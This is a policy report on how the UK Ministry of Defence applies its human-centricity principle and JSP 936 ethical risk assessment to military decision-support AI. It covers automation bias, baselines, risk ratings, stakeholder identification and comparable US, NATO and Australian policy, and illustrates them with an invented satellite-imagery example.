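# Human-Centricity in Military Decision-Support AI: Weighing Workload Gains against Errors, Fatigue and Loss of Judgement

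## What decision-support AI does and what human-centricity asks of it

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and presents findings or recommendations to a person, who then makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software to the 1970s, when it relied on elaborate decision trees. A simple older tool can use an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it will fly, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn patterns from large collections of data, so armed forces can apply them to material that no formula covers, such as drone video or intercepted telephone calls. However, the behaviour of these systems is harder to predict and explain.

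Several military decision-support systems are in wartime use. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists Israel's Gospel and Lavender, Ukraine's Delta and the US Maven Smart System. The usual argument for such systems starts from the volume of data. According to *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence research laboratory Dstl, it would take millions of analysts to get through everything now available.

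The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) has committed to judging AI systems by their effects on people as well as by the work they save, a principle it calls human-centricity. Applying this principle to decision support requires knowing fairly exactly where the software enters a decision and how it affects the person deciding.

### From sensor to strike decision

Targeting means choosing people or objects to act against and matching weapons or other means to them. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes a cycle in which staff designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets, and in which software can assist at every stage. In an invented example, a drone films a lorry pulling up beside a warehouse at dusk, and the footage goes to an intelligence analyst.

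A person or a model first has to notice the lorry. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 largely for this job, because people were going through drone video by hand. By 2019 the footage from the Middle East came to more than 4 million hours. Thousands of people labelled and sorted images to teach computer-vision models what vehicles and buildings look like from the air. A trained model marks the lorry and categorises it, creating a flag for a person to review.

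The flag is of little use until someone connects it with other reports, and AI now does part of that too. Palantir, the American company that builds Maven's software, sells a platform called MetaConstellation that combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Users can set rules that trigger an alert and ask the system questions in ordinary English. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes Maven as a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes. In the invented case, the combined data place the lorry near a telephone that interests the analysts and in a district where an older report mentioned weapons.

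Language models then turn the material into prose. Wood and colleagues describe a product from Primer that, by the company's account, filters music and interference out of intercepted Russian audio, translates the speech and reduces it to bullet points. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot because a wrong summary can read as smoothly as a right one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, warns that believable but incorrect text may lead operators to make poor decisions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University adds that language models can fabricate justifications for their claims.

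The model that generates the text can also change while the product keeps its name, and tests of one model's summaries provide little evidence about the next one's. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* reports that Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic with OpenAI by late September.

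Some systems also propose and rank targets. Lavender assigns people a risk score based on patterns in their calls and messages, their social media connections and how often they move house, and the highest scores mark individuals for possible lethal action. Gospel does similar work for buildings, tunnels and other structures. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mostly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and Israel plays the system down as a glorified spreadsheet. CSET argues that predictions from physical laws are much better founded than predictions about people, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. Yet a forecast of where the lorry will be in ten minutes and a score for its driver's allegiance may appear on the same screen with the same apparent precision.

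Software may also suggest a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. The whole sequence can be very fast. US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the war (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

Suppose, though, that the detector was wrong about the lorry's cargo, which was flour. The mistaken label appears on the fused map and in the summary, and it contributes to the warehouse's ranking. A commander who checks all three will find that they agree, although they all rely on the same detection. JSP 936 partly addresses this problem. Where a system gives "advice" to an operator (the person who works with it directly), it recommends that the responsible team identify alternative sources of information and their provenance, to understand how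 far the AI influences the decision. This is not an obligation, because the JSP uses "should", which marks recommended practice, rather than "must".

### A human decision at the end

Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force without further human intervention once a person has activated them. A decision-support system may have no connection to a weapon at all. British policy treats the two differently. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) states that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, and it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Decision support meets that requirement almost by definition, since a person takes the final step.

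Even so, Wood and colleagues worry that staff given a ranked list of people by target-nomination software will hand over the moral weight of choosing whom to kill, while formally keeping the choice. They argue that autonomous weapons raise this problem less sharply. Their main worry about a missile that selects a tank to strike within preset limits is whether it works reliably.

A signature on an approval proves that a person decided, but not that they judged independently, meaning that they were able to reach a different answer and willing to do so if the evidence supported it. The approving officer sees what earlier stages passed on, not the hours of video in which the detector found nothing. Those earlier stages make up most of the work. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. The order of a list and the wording of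 a recommendation also affect what the officer takes seriously. When time is short, the officer may have no practical way to go back to the raw material, and then becomes what Nadibaidze and colleagues call a "rubber stamp".

Approval records cannot show whether an operator is still checking the system's nominations. If an operator approves 98 of 100, the system may have been right 98 times or the operator may have stopped looking, and the log would be identical. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which nominations were wrong and whether the operator caught them.

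Kahn and colleagues are reluctant to blame the software for any of this. They think that early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review Lavender's output were probably incorrect, and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They argue that automation bias is mainly a matter of human factors and training. They may well be right, but the system still needs to be assessed, and the assessment should cover how people use it. Examining the code alone would miss a threshold that commanders choose or a habit of hurried review.

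### The principle

In June 2022, the MOD published five ethical principles for AI in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It drew them up with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. An ethics panel of soldiers, officials, engineers, philosophers and lawyers advised on the text but had no decision-making power.

Human-centricity is the first of the MOD's five principles for AI-enabled systems. The impact of these systems on humans "must be assessed and considered", which the MOD says means assessing "a full range of effects both positive and negative" and doing so "across the entire system lifecycle". The other four are responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

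The accompanying commentary requires respect for MOD personnel, civilians and the targets of military action. It calls for effects on people to be as positive as possible, with priority for human life and wellbeing, "while taking account of military necessity". It also states that using a system may be unethical where the harm to people outweighs the benefits, and that there may be a strong ethical case for using one that leads to a better outcome. An assessor who lists only dangers or only savings has therefore not applied the principle.

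Read strictly, the 2022 wording could be satisfied by a ministry that considered every effect and then did as it liked. The Ministry of Defence repeated the sentence word for word in JSP 936 in November 2024, but attached firmer duties to it. Teams must identify everyone whom the development or use of a system affects, assess the impact on each group, and show that the good effects justify the bad. They must do so for every mode of operation and every level of autonomy the system offers. The directive separates harmful effects from the military effect that a commander intends, and asks for a clear demonstration that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider negative impact even when force is the purpose. For the kinds of impact to consider it borrows from the MOD's human security policy, which covers matters such as physical harm, health, food, livelihood and access to information. (JSP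 936 announces seven such factors and then lists eight.)

Neither document sets out how to weigh benefits against harms. An analyst's saved evening and a stranger's increased risk of death both count, but the assessor must decide how much. The practice is also new. The cover note to JSP 936 describes it as in many respects an "aiming point", and *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a UK Ministry of Defence report on how its organisations were putting the principles into effect, found implementation to be "at a formative stage".

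"Human-centric" has a second meaning in this field. Dstl uses the word for technology designed around the way people work. A tool could suit the analyst well and still fail the MOD's principle because of its effects on people on the ground.

### Workload, reliance and skill

Most of the terms for how a system affects its users come from human-factors research, the study of how people perform with machines. The examples below all concern one analyst who reviews what the system flags in drone video.

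| Term | Meaning | At the analyst's desk |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | The mental and time demand a task places on a person, relative to that person's capacity | She has six hours of video to clear in a four-hour shift |
| Overreliance | Accepting the system's output when it is wrong | She passes on a "missile launcher" that is really a crane |
| Underreliance | Rejecting the system's output when it is right | She dismisses a real launcher as another glitch |
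| Automation bias | The tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement | A reliable field report contradicts the flag, and she goes with the flag |
| Algorithm aversion | The tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine | She doubts an identification that she would have taken from a colleague |
| Trust calibration | Matching a person's trust in a system to its actual reliability in the conditions at hand | She leans on the detector in clear daylight, where it does well, and rechecks its work at dusk, where it does badly |
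| Deskilling | The loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it | After two years of reviewing flags she can no longer find a camouflaged vehicle in raw video |

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that contribute to particular acts of overreliance and underreliance. Kahn and colleagues divide the errors of automation bias into errors of commission, in which an analyst acts on a wrong flag, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because no flag appeared. Errors of omission are harder to notice afterwards because there is no wrong flag to find.

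More accurate software does not necessarily prevent automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users have little reason to keep checking a detector that is nearly always right. Total errors may still fall, so an assessor needs to know both how often the machine errs and how often the user catches those errors.

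People can also die when operators distrust a system's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. Telling operators to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped that crew.

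Workload seems the easiest of these concepts to measure. The NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire, asks people how demanding they found a task, and Dstl recommends giving it before a system arrives and at intervals afterwards. But the Dstl guide treats whether analysts have less to do and whether the technology improves their analysis as separate questions. Analysts told Dstl that working beside some systems felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". They spend some of the time they save working out why the AI gave its answer.

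### Why the gain is easier to count than the harm

Within weeks of installing a detector, a unit can count the hours it has saved. The savings can be large. Kahn and colleagues cite one account in which twenty people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war.

The harms of decision-support AI appear later than the gains, if anyone notices them at all. Lost skill may stay hidden until the system fails, or until the analysts who learned the work without it have left. A missed target produces no flag or report. Dstl's researchers found that people in intelligence work rarely know what would have happened if they had acted differently, which makes even a clear improvement difficult to prove. Evidence about civilians can take longer still. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American targeting with AI in Somalia and found no evidence that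 it had reduced harm. His main finding is that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, though this does not by itself show that AI caused the rise. He published in November 2026, almost nine years after Maven first went into operation.

The harm also tends to fall on people who don't use the system. If the detector mistakes flour for weapons, the analyst still has a shorter shift and her unit can still report the time saved. The driver and the people in the warehouse, whom nobody surveys, suffer the consequences of the error.

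## Starting the assessment: the questions, the baseline and who signs

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) puts human-centricity into practice through the AI ethical risk assessment, which every team that develops or uses AI must carry out. The rules are in paragraphs 86 to 94 of its directive JSP 936. A team must assess its system at the start of a project and again whenever a material change in scope or outputs suggests that the risk has changed. The requirement covers decision support, since the directive names object recognition in surveillance imagery and software that helps staff develop courses of action. The directive excludes public search engines and common office tools whose outputs matter little.

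Teams have to judge for themselves which changes are material. For example, a unit might buy a detector to count lorries at a border crossing, and a year later someone might start copying its output into a target list. The team would then need to do a new assessment, because the scope has changed even though the code has not. A supplier's update is harder to judge, because it may alter what the model flags without changing the model's purpose.

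Only part of the procedure is public. Part 1 of JSP 936 contains the orders, and Part 2 contains the toolkit that explains how to carry them out. The training card on *JSP 936* says that Part 2 is closed to the general public but that this may change. However, the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) outline the toolkit as a Dstl specialist presented it that September. In the first stage, a team makes a quick assessment using a five-question template, question sheets and a library of earlier cases. Projects that score medium or higher go on to a second stage, in which the team should consult experts and stakeholders. A log records the risks, the benefits sought and the mitigations.

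Outsiders know the rest only through training cards that a King's College London team made under a Dstl contract to get AI developers talking about ethics. The cards give the wording of the five questions and the one-page format of the question sheets. They also mention a tool for identifying stakeholders and, in *How do you identify ethical risk?*, a collection of short method cards on how to approach people. They carry a disclaimer that using them does not replace the assessment.

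### The activity without AI

The card *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?* says that teams should first consider the ethical risks of the activity "whether or not an AI-enabled system is involved", and only then the benefits and risks of AI. They should also consider the disadvantages of leaving the system out.

The assessor establishes a baseline before examining the software because much of the harm may already be there. The baseline is how the same work is done, and how well, without the AI system. For example, when analysts search satellite images for vehicles that a headquarters may strike, people on the ground can be misidentified and killed with no AI involved. An assessment that starts with the software may blame it for all of this harm, or may ignore the danger because it is not new. With a baseline, the assessor can measure the AI's effect as the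 difference from it.

JSP 936 requires the team to consider whether existing performance targets are still acceptable when AI replaces or complements an existing approach, including human decision-making. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new arrangement is "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning no worse overall. But an overall comparison can hide a bad trade-off, such as fewer misses in open country but more false alarms in a crowded town.

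The following example is invented. Each day a satellite delivers 10,000 image tiles, of which 50 show a vehicle of interest. Analysts working unaided spend 15 seconds on each tile, find 40 of the 50 vehicles and wrongly report another 50. The tool scans every tile first and flags 45 of the 50 vehicles, plus 199 (2 per cent) of the other 9,950 tiles. An analyst then spends 60 seconds reviewing each flag.

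| | Analysts alone | With the tool, before anyone has reviewed the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Images a person must look at | 10,000 tiles | 244 flagged tiles |
| Time for each | 15 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Total viewing time per day | 41 hours 40 minutes | 4 hours 4 minutes |
| Vehicles of interest | 40 found, 10 missed | 45 flagged, 5 not flagged |
| False alarms | 50 reported | 199 flagged |

The two columns are not yet comparable on errors because the first shows what analysts report at the end of the day and the second shows what they receive.

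The baseline also needs checking. Knowing that analysts find 40 of 50 vehicles requires an independent record of what the tiles contain. The figure of 41 hours 40 minutes assumes that the unit examines every tile. With only 20 hours of analyst time a day, it would examine 4,800 tiles and find about 19 vehicles if they were evenly spread. Compared with that practice, the tool would save 16 hours rather than nearly 38, but it would bring many more vehicles to an analyst's attention. Claiming both the full 38 hours and the extra detections would count the same benefit twice.

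### Five questions

The Five Question Primer is for triage. A team does not have to answer everything at once, and it records its answers in a log that it adds to as evidence comes in. A first attempt for the invented tool might look like this.

| Question in the primer | First answer for the invented imagery tool |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to achieve? | Find one type of vehicle in each day's tiles and report it to an intelligence cell. The tool takes over the first look at every tile and supports the analyst's decision to report. |
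| Why are you using AI? | To cut viewing time from 41 hours 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The alternatives are more analysts, a search of fewer tiles, or a simple filter that discards cloud and open water. |
| Who might it affect, and how? | Analysts, the commander who acts on their reports, the vehicles' crews, and civilians who live nearby or drive something similar. Before the tool enters service, the people who label its training images. |
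| Where will people use it? | In a headquarters working in shifts, on daytime images of one region. Reports go onto a shared map, and some requests leave only minutes for review. |
| How might it fail, and with what consequences? | It leaves five vehicles unflagged. Tired analysts accept false flags. Another unit uses the reports as a target list. Or analysts stop trusting it and return to a full search that they no longer have the staff to complete. |

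The primer's first question is which human decisions the system replaces, supports or informs. When the tool flags a tile, it informs the analyst, who still makes the decision. On a typical day, no person looks at the other 9,756 tiles, so for those the tool has replaced a human decision. The five vehicles it failed to flag are among them.

The second question is about other approaches, including the existing one, so a statement that the tool is fast is not enough to answer it. The answer also matters later, because under JSP 936 the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology for any AI component with a risk rated major or higher, and get the reasoning agreed through the governance chain. The directive's reason is that AI can behave in unpredictable and opaque ways.

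The fifth question covers misuse and disuse as well as breakdown, so the team has to consider what happens when people ignore a good system.

The question sheets come next, with one page for each of the five ethical principles. Each page sets out the main requirements, links to policy and lists key questions. The questions are not public, but JSP 936 sets out what the answers must cover. Human-centricity includes the duty, described earlier, to assess every affected group. For responsibility, the team must state where human involvement takes place and who is accountable in every agreed context of use. For understanding, it must work out how much analysts and commanders need to know to use the tool responsibly. For bias and harm mitigation, it must analyse the data and models for unwanted bias. For example, a detector trained mostly on desert scenes might mistake farm machinery in a green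 valley for military vehicles. Reliability requires a defined operating context, which the team must communicate to operators and risk owners.

Teams under wartime pressure may see all this as a luxury. The risk-assessment card warns that doing something stupid faster than an opponent gives no strategic advantage, but it accepts that urgent requirements may call for an amended approach. It suggests using the case library so that teams don't have to start from nothing.

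### The rating and the signature

Each use of AI receives an overall risk rating that combines the impact of a harm with its likelihood. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating in JSP 936 | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The MOD's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A body with oversight across defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
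| Moderate or minor | The top-level organisation responsible, such as the Army, which may delegate approval |

A project may have to go to ministers because of its ethical risk, even if its cost is far below the usual threshold. Two kinds of application also merit special attention: AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and AI in novel or contentious uses. Where the risk warrants ownership at the top of the department, the team must refer the project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets AI policy. The invented tool fires no weapons, but its reports may lead to a strike, so a team could argue either way about whether it counts as AI in kinetic effects. The framework for identifying contentious uses is in Part 2, which is unpublished.

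The labels do not quite match across the documents either. JSP 936 has five ratings. The card lists four, omitting "severe", and the panel minutes use medium, high and very high. Part 2 presumably explains how these correspond. The card cites JSP 892, the MOD's general risk policy, for the calculation. Neither JSP 936 nor the card gives the point at which a moderate risk becomes a major one. The imagery tool's worst outcome, a strike on a family's lorry, is grave but depends on several later mistakes, so two careful teams could rate it differently.

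### Why residual risk favours the optimist

JSP 936 sets the level of approval by residual risk, which is the risk that remains when controls are in place and working as intended. It expressly rejects using inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls, or target risk, which is the level the organisation hopes to reach. There is a good case for this choice, because much of what armed forces do would look severe without controls. Ratings based on inherent risk would therefore send many routine projects to the second permanent secretary, and approval at that level would soon become a formality.

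For decision support, though, the main control is usually a person checking the output. The invented tool sends analysts 199 false flags a day. If they reject 95 per cent of them, about 10 false reports leave the cell, a fifth of the 50 that unaided analysts produced. If they reject half, about 100 get through, twice the baseline. Analysts have to reject roughly three-quarters to match the baseline. The software is the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed rejection rate.

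The favourable figure can end up in the assessment without anyone being dishonest. The MOD intends analysts to check carefully, and the definition of residual risk assumes that they do. The team that wants the tool makes the first assessment, and it has an incentive to believe the checking will be good, because a lower rating keeps the approval decision closer to the team.

JSP 936 contains some checks on this. Senior leaders must review the ethical risks, with evidence and advice from suitably qualified people. Teams must also demonstrate that the AI meets its performance targets, with more confidence where failure would be more serious. But those targets apply to the AI components, so a detector can meet all of them while its reviewers accept false flags. The directive's human-factors rules are more useful because they require teams to involve users in testing. A trial with ordinary analysts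 on full shifts would measure their rejection rate. The team could then rate the tool twice, once at that rate and once assuming that analysts accept every flag. If the two ratings lead to different signatories, the approver should know that the case depends on the analysts' attention.

### What the MOD found in practice

Each part of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) has a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who answers for its governance of AI. *Laying the Groundwork*, the MOD's October 2025 summary of these officers' first assurance statements, lists seventeen bodies with a RAISO, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. RAISOs set up governance and routes for escalating problems, but they do not test or certify systems.

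Their most significant problem, across all the statements, was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, whose evidence is supposed to keep residual-risk estimates accurate. Some RAISOs relied on technical experts who helped alongside their main jobs. This worked for select projects, but the MOD expects the arrangement to need strengthening as AI spreads. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics.

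The MOD found that organisations managed ethics differently, and judged the differences appropriate to the risks each held. Staff handle risks at the lowest appropriate level and escalate the more significant ones. The work of turning general policy into guidance for particular uses was still unfinished. According to the report, organisations without enough expertise may also struggle to act as informed customers when dealing with suppliers.

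All of this is self-reported, and the MOD published no count of assessments completed, ratings given or projects refused. The report therefore gives fair evidence of where the organisations find the work difficult, but almost none about whether the procedure has ever changed a system.

The MOD must review JSP 936 at least every two years, and the current version dates from November 2024, so a review is due by November 2026. AGORA's policy tracker entry, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, still showed that version in April 2026, and no replacement appears to have been published by early October. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* reports that the Defence AI Centre issued a handbook for practitioners in 2026 with templates, evidence requirements and escalation routes, although its legal and ethical part was still in development when he wrote.

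There is political pressure to adopt AI quickly. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter dated 10 June, the defence secretary and senior leaders told staff to "be bold" and called for a shift away from scepticism about AI. They promised to develop the legal and ethical framework. They also set up a taskforce that will work first on intelligence fusion, a form of decision support. More decision-support systems will therefore need assessing while qualified assessors are in short supply.

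### The United States, NATO and Australia

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on lethal autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires developers to test and evaluate the hardware and software of the weapons it covers. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and training and doctrine must teach them the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions. These requirements would suit a target-recommendation system well.

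But the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. In their view, policymakers have paid these systems little attention because they wrongly assume that giving a person the final say preserves human judgement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to these systems, naming an accountable individual for each engagement and having operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. Those reviews would use up a good deal of the time the software saves.

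Despite the gap in 3000.09, decision support is still subject to the department's separate directive on the law of war. But there is no common way to assess the software. A team set up under section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act is due to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, but had not yet done so when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote.

The scope of 3000.09 may also be changing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. On 13 August, the official list, *DoW Issuances*, from the US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), still showed the January 2023 edition. It is unclear whether the update appeared on time and whether it covers decision support.

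NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI date from October 2021 and were revised in July 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The principles call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. The *AI Handbook* for commanders from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, recommends human oversight and rigorous validation. A NATO review board was developing a certification standard in November 2024, according to JSP 936, but the standard's current status is uncertain.

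Australia's current policy comes closer to the British one and does apply to decision support. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) requires staff to consider the "planned, likely and potential impact on humans" of every AI technology and its use. A named Accountable Officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and tell any successor about them before handing over the system. Controls must be proportionate to the likely and potential consequences. The policy has no public table of ratings and approval levels, so outsiders cannot tell how senior the person who signs will be.

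An older Australian method, published in 2021, is more detailed but has never been government policy. It groups 20 topics under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The Defence Science and Technology Group describes the method's three tools: a checklist, a risk matrix and, for larger programmes above a certain level of ethical risk, a formal legal and ethical assurance plan.

Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, formally tested the method for the first time. They applied it to a hypothetical command system based on a real research prototype, which one operator had used to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise. Since each vehicle usually needs about four people, they calculated that the operator could replace 68 or more. This figure provides a baseline for staffing but doesn't measure how well those people would have made decisions.

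Their analysis of decision quality in the imagined system found that the fastest or most accurate algorithm does not always help a decision-maker most. A less efficient algorithm may sometimes be preferable if it reasons more the way people are expected to. They also found gaps in defence policy on accountability, training and data. The work took one full-time post about three months, which they say limited how widely they could consult.

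## Identifying everyone the system affects

A team can assess a system's effects only on the people it has thought to include. Paragraph 52 of JSP 936 requires the identification of everyone affected, including the targets of military action as well as MOD personnel and civilians. To help with this, the MOD's toolkit includes a Stakeholder Identification Tool, which sorts people into six roles.

Teams may not always do the stakeholder exercise. In *Humanitarian Assistance AI*, a training case about a fictional relief-planning system, the team does the exercise after noting that its project is not an urgent purchase. This suggests that urgent projects, such as wartime purchases of targeting software, could skip it, although paragraph 52 makes no exception for urgency.

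### Six roles

The training card *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?* defines the roles and gives examples of each.

| Role | What these people do, or how the system touches them | Examples in intelligence and targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Build, own, buy, document or maintain the system | Data scientists, suppliers, procurement managers |
| Operators | Give the system inputs and receive its outputs | Intelligence analysts, drone operators |
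| Executors, or decision-makers | Make decisions that the system informs | Operational commanders, tactical operators, intelligence analysts |
| Decision subjects | Experience the effects of those decisions | Enemy combatants, civilians in the area, MOD personnel |
| Data subjects | Appear in the data that trained the system | Enemy combatants, social media users, people in open image databases |
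| Examiners | Audit, test or investigate the system | Data scientists, lawyers, policy advisers |

Even the creators can be a large group. In January 2026 the MOD named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for Asgard, a programme meant to help the army find and strike targets faster. The companies range from the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing to BT and Deloitte, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026).

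One analyst can hold several roles. She is an operator when she opens a flagged satellite image, and a decision-maker when she chooses whether to report the vehicle in it. If the supplier retrains the model on her corrections, she has helped create it. She becomes an examiner if her unit asks her to test an update, and a decision subject if her superiors use the tool's results to set her shifts.

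These roles give her different interests. As an operator she may want a quick, uncluttered screen, but as a decision-maker she needs time to look at other evidence. As an examiner she must be free to report that the tool is poor, which is harder if she helped to train it. According to the card, creators often test their own systems. For large or ethically risky projects, JSP 936 recommends an ethics manager and an independent way of checking the ethics work.

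The same six roles, in very similar words, appear in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), earlier research that the MOD helped to fund. The paper uses them to work out who needs what kind of explanation from a machine-learning system. One of its scenarios is a military operation to kill or capture someone. Analysts operate the system, the mission commander decides, and a tribunal may examine the order afterwards. The decision subject is "the target, or agent identified as the target", which allows for mistaken identity. The scenario doesn't list bystanders, although they would fit the general definition of a decision subject and the MOD's card does mention civilians. A team that concentrates on the target can still overlook them.

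The roles also describe how people relate to the system rather than to its risks. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas et al. (2025) ask whether each person decides about a risk, benefits from it or bears it. They use "domination", a term from political theory, to examine cases where someone suffers from another person's decision about an AI system without having a say in it. A lorry driver whose vehicle resembles a missile launcher is in this position, because the commander decides about the risk and benefits from it while the driver only bears it.

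### Seven factors, or eight

Once a team has listed the people the system affects, it has to work out what could happen to them. For this, paragraph 53 of JSP 936 uses the factors of human security, an approach that covers the safety of individuals and communities as well as states.

The paragraph refers to seven factors but lists eight, probably because the Ministry of Defence's *Human Security in Defence* (2024), a policy known as JSP 985, describes them as "seven plus one". Seven come from a 1994 report by the United Nations Development Programme: personal or physical, political, economic, cultural or community, health, food, and environmental. British defence added information, which covers false information and the loss of access to information. The training card *What does Human Centricity mean in the context of AI development* lists only the original seven, so a team that relied on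 it could overlook the information factor when assessing a system that outputs only information.

Suppose a mistaken report from the hypothetical imagery tool leads to a strike on a lorry taking flour to a bakery. Most assessors would think of the driver's injuries, which come under the physical factor. The food factor prompts them to consider who depended on the bakery, and the economic factor who lived on the driver's wages. If other drivers then avoid the road, a clinic may run out of medicine, which harms the health of people far from the strike. Fewer factors will matter for the analysts. For example, reviewing flags may affect their health, and the tool may give them a false picture of what is in the images they never open.

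The summaries of JSP 985 in JSP 936 are sometimes narrower than the policy. JSP 985 defines political insecurity as living in a society that does not honour people's basic human rights, whereas the summary refers to upholding the UK's democratic values. On health, JSP 985 covers safe water and medical services, but the summary mentions only preventing illness through a healthy lifestyle. Much of the training card's explanation is about life in Britain, including food banks and jury service. Developers whose detector will search another country would do better to work from JSP 985.

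### The imagery tool's stakeholders

A first stakeholder list for the invented imagery tool might look like this.

| Group | Likely benefit | Likely harm | How to learn the group's interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior analysts | Less time spent on empty images | Less practice at searching unaided; reluctance to overrule the tool | Private interviews without supervisors; trials on ordinary shifts |
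| Intelligence cell that receives the reports | More vehicles reported, and sooner | False reports that look as solid as true ones | Follow sample reports through the cell and ask staff what they took them to mean |
| Commander | A fuller picture before deciding | Pressure to act at the tool's pace | Interviews and exercises that include wrong reports |
| Allied troops | Earlier warning of enemy vehicles | Attack by mistake; reliance on shared reports whose limits they don't know | Liaison officers; joint exercises; the ally's own rules on AI |
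| Civilians near a target | Fewer mistaken strikes, if identification improves | Death, injury, or loss of home, work, food or water | Direct contact where safe; otherwise several substitutes |
| Crews of the vehicles sought | Little, unless better identification spares medical vehicles | Death or injury; attack after surrender if nobody notices it | Legal and medical advisers can explain their protections, but cannot speak for them |
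| People who label training images | Paid work | Monotony and eye strain; no say in how others use their work | Interviews through the supplier, without managers present |

Junior analysts may not speak openly to the assessors because of rank, even though they work in the same building. JSP 936 requires an open culture in which people of any rank or grade feel safe to discuss an AI system's problems and take part in the risk assessment. But a junior analyst may still not want to tell a colonel that she accepts most flags because she is tired.

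The directive has a more concrete remedy for the intelligence cell. Staff must clearly label documents and images they have made with the help of AI. Where the risk is high, information about how the developers built and checked the AI should also be available to whoever owns the risk of decisions based on the product. But a label helps only if it is copied along with the information. Once someone has typed the vehicle's position onto a shared map, the next reader may see only a symbol.

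JSP 936 lists allied forces among its stakeholder groups, but it places a weaker duty on the MOD when Britain supplies AI to an ally than when Britain receives it. Before the UK uses another country's AI, the responsible senior officer *must* be satisfied that it meets British ethics policy. When Britain supplies the AI, the officer *should* be satisfied, as far as possible, that the ally's use would follow that policy. Troops and civilians can therefore be affected by an ally's choices that the original assessment team has little power to check.

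### People whom the team cannot consult

Some decision subjects are easy to reach. When software allocates career postings, for example, the decision subjects work for the MOD. But the subjects of a surveillance system may belong to an enemy force, and the stakeholder card acknowledges that engaging with them directly may be impossible.

JSP 985 calls for "meaningful engagement with communities", where feasible, to learn what protection civilians want. But a team could hardly ask residents about a vehicle search without revealing what it was looking for, and residents who talk to foreign officers may suffer for it. The team may not even know which country the tool will search.

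JSP 936 requires teams to involve users in testing, and a footnote defines users to include people the system affects. Taken literally, this gives a farmer living under the satellite's path a place in the trials. The MOD is very unlikely to have meant that for a live targeting tool, but the definition gives assessors a reason to insist on the best available substitute for involving such people.

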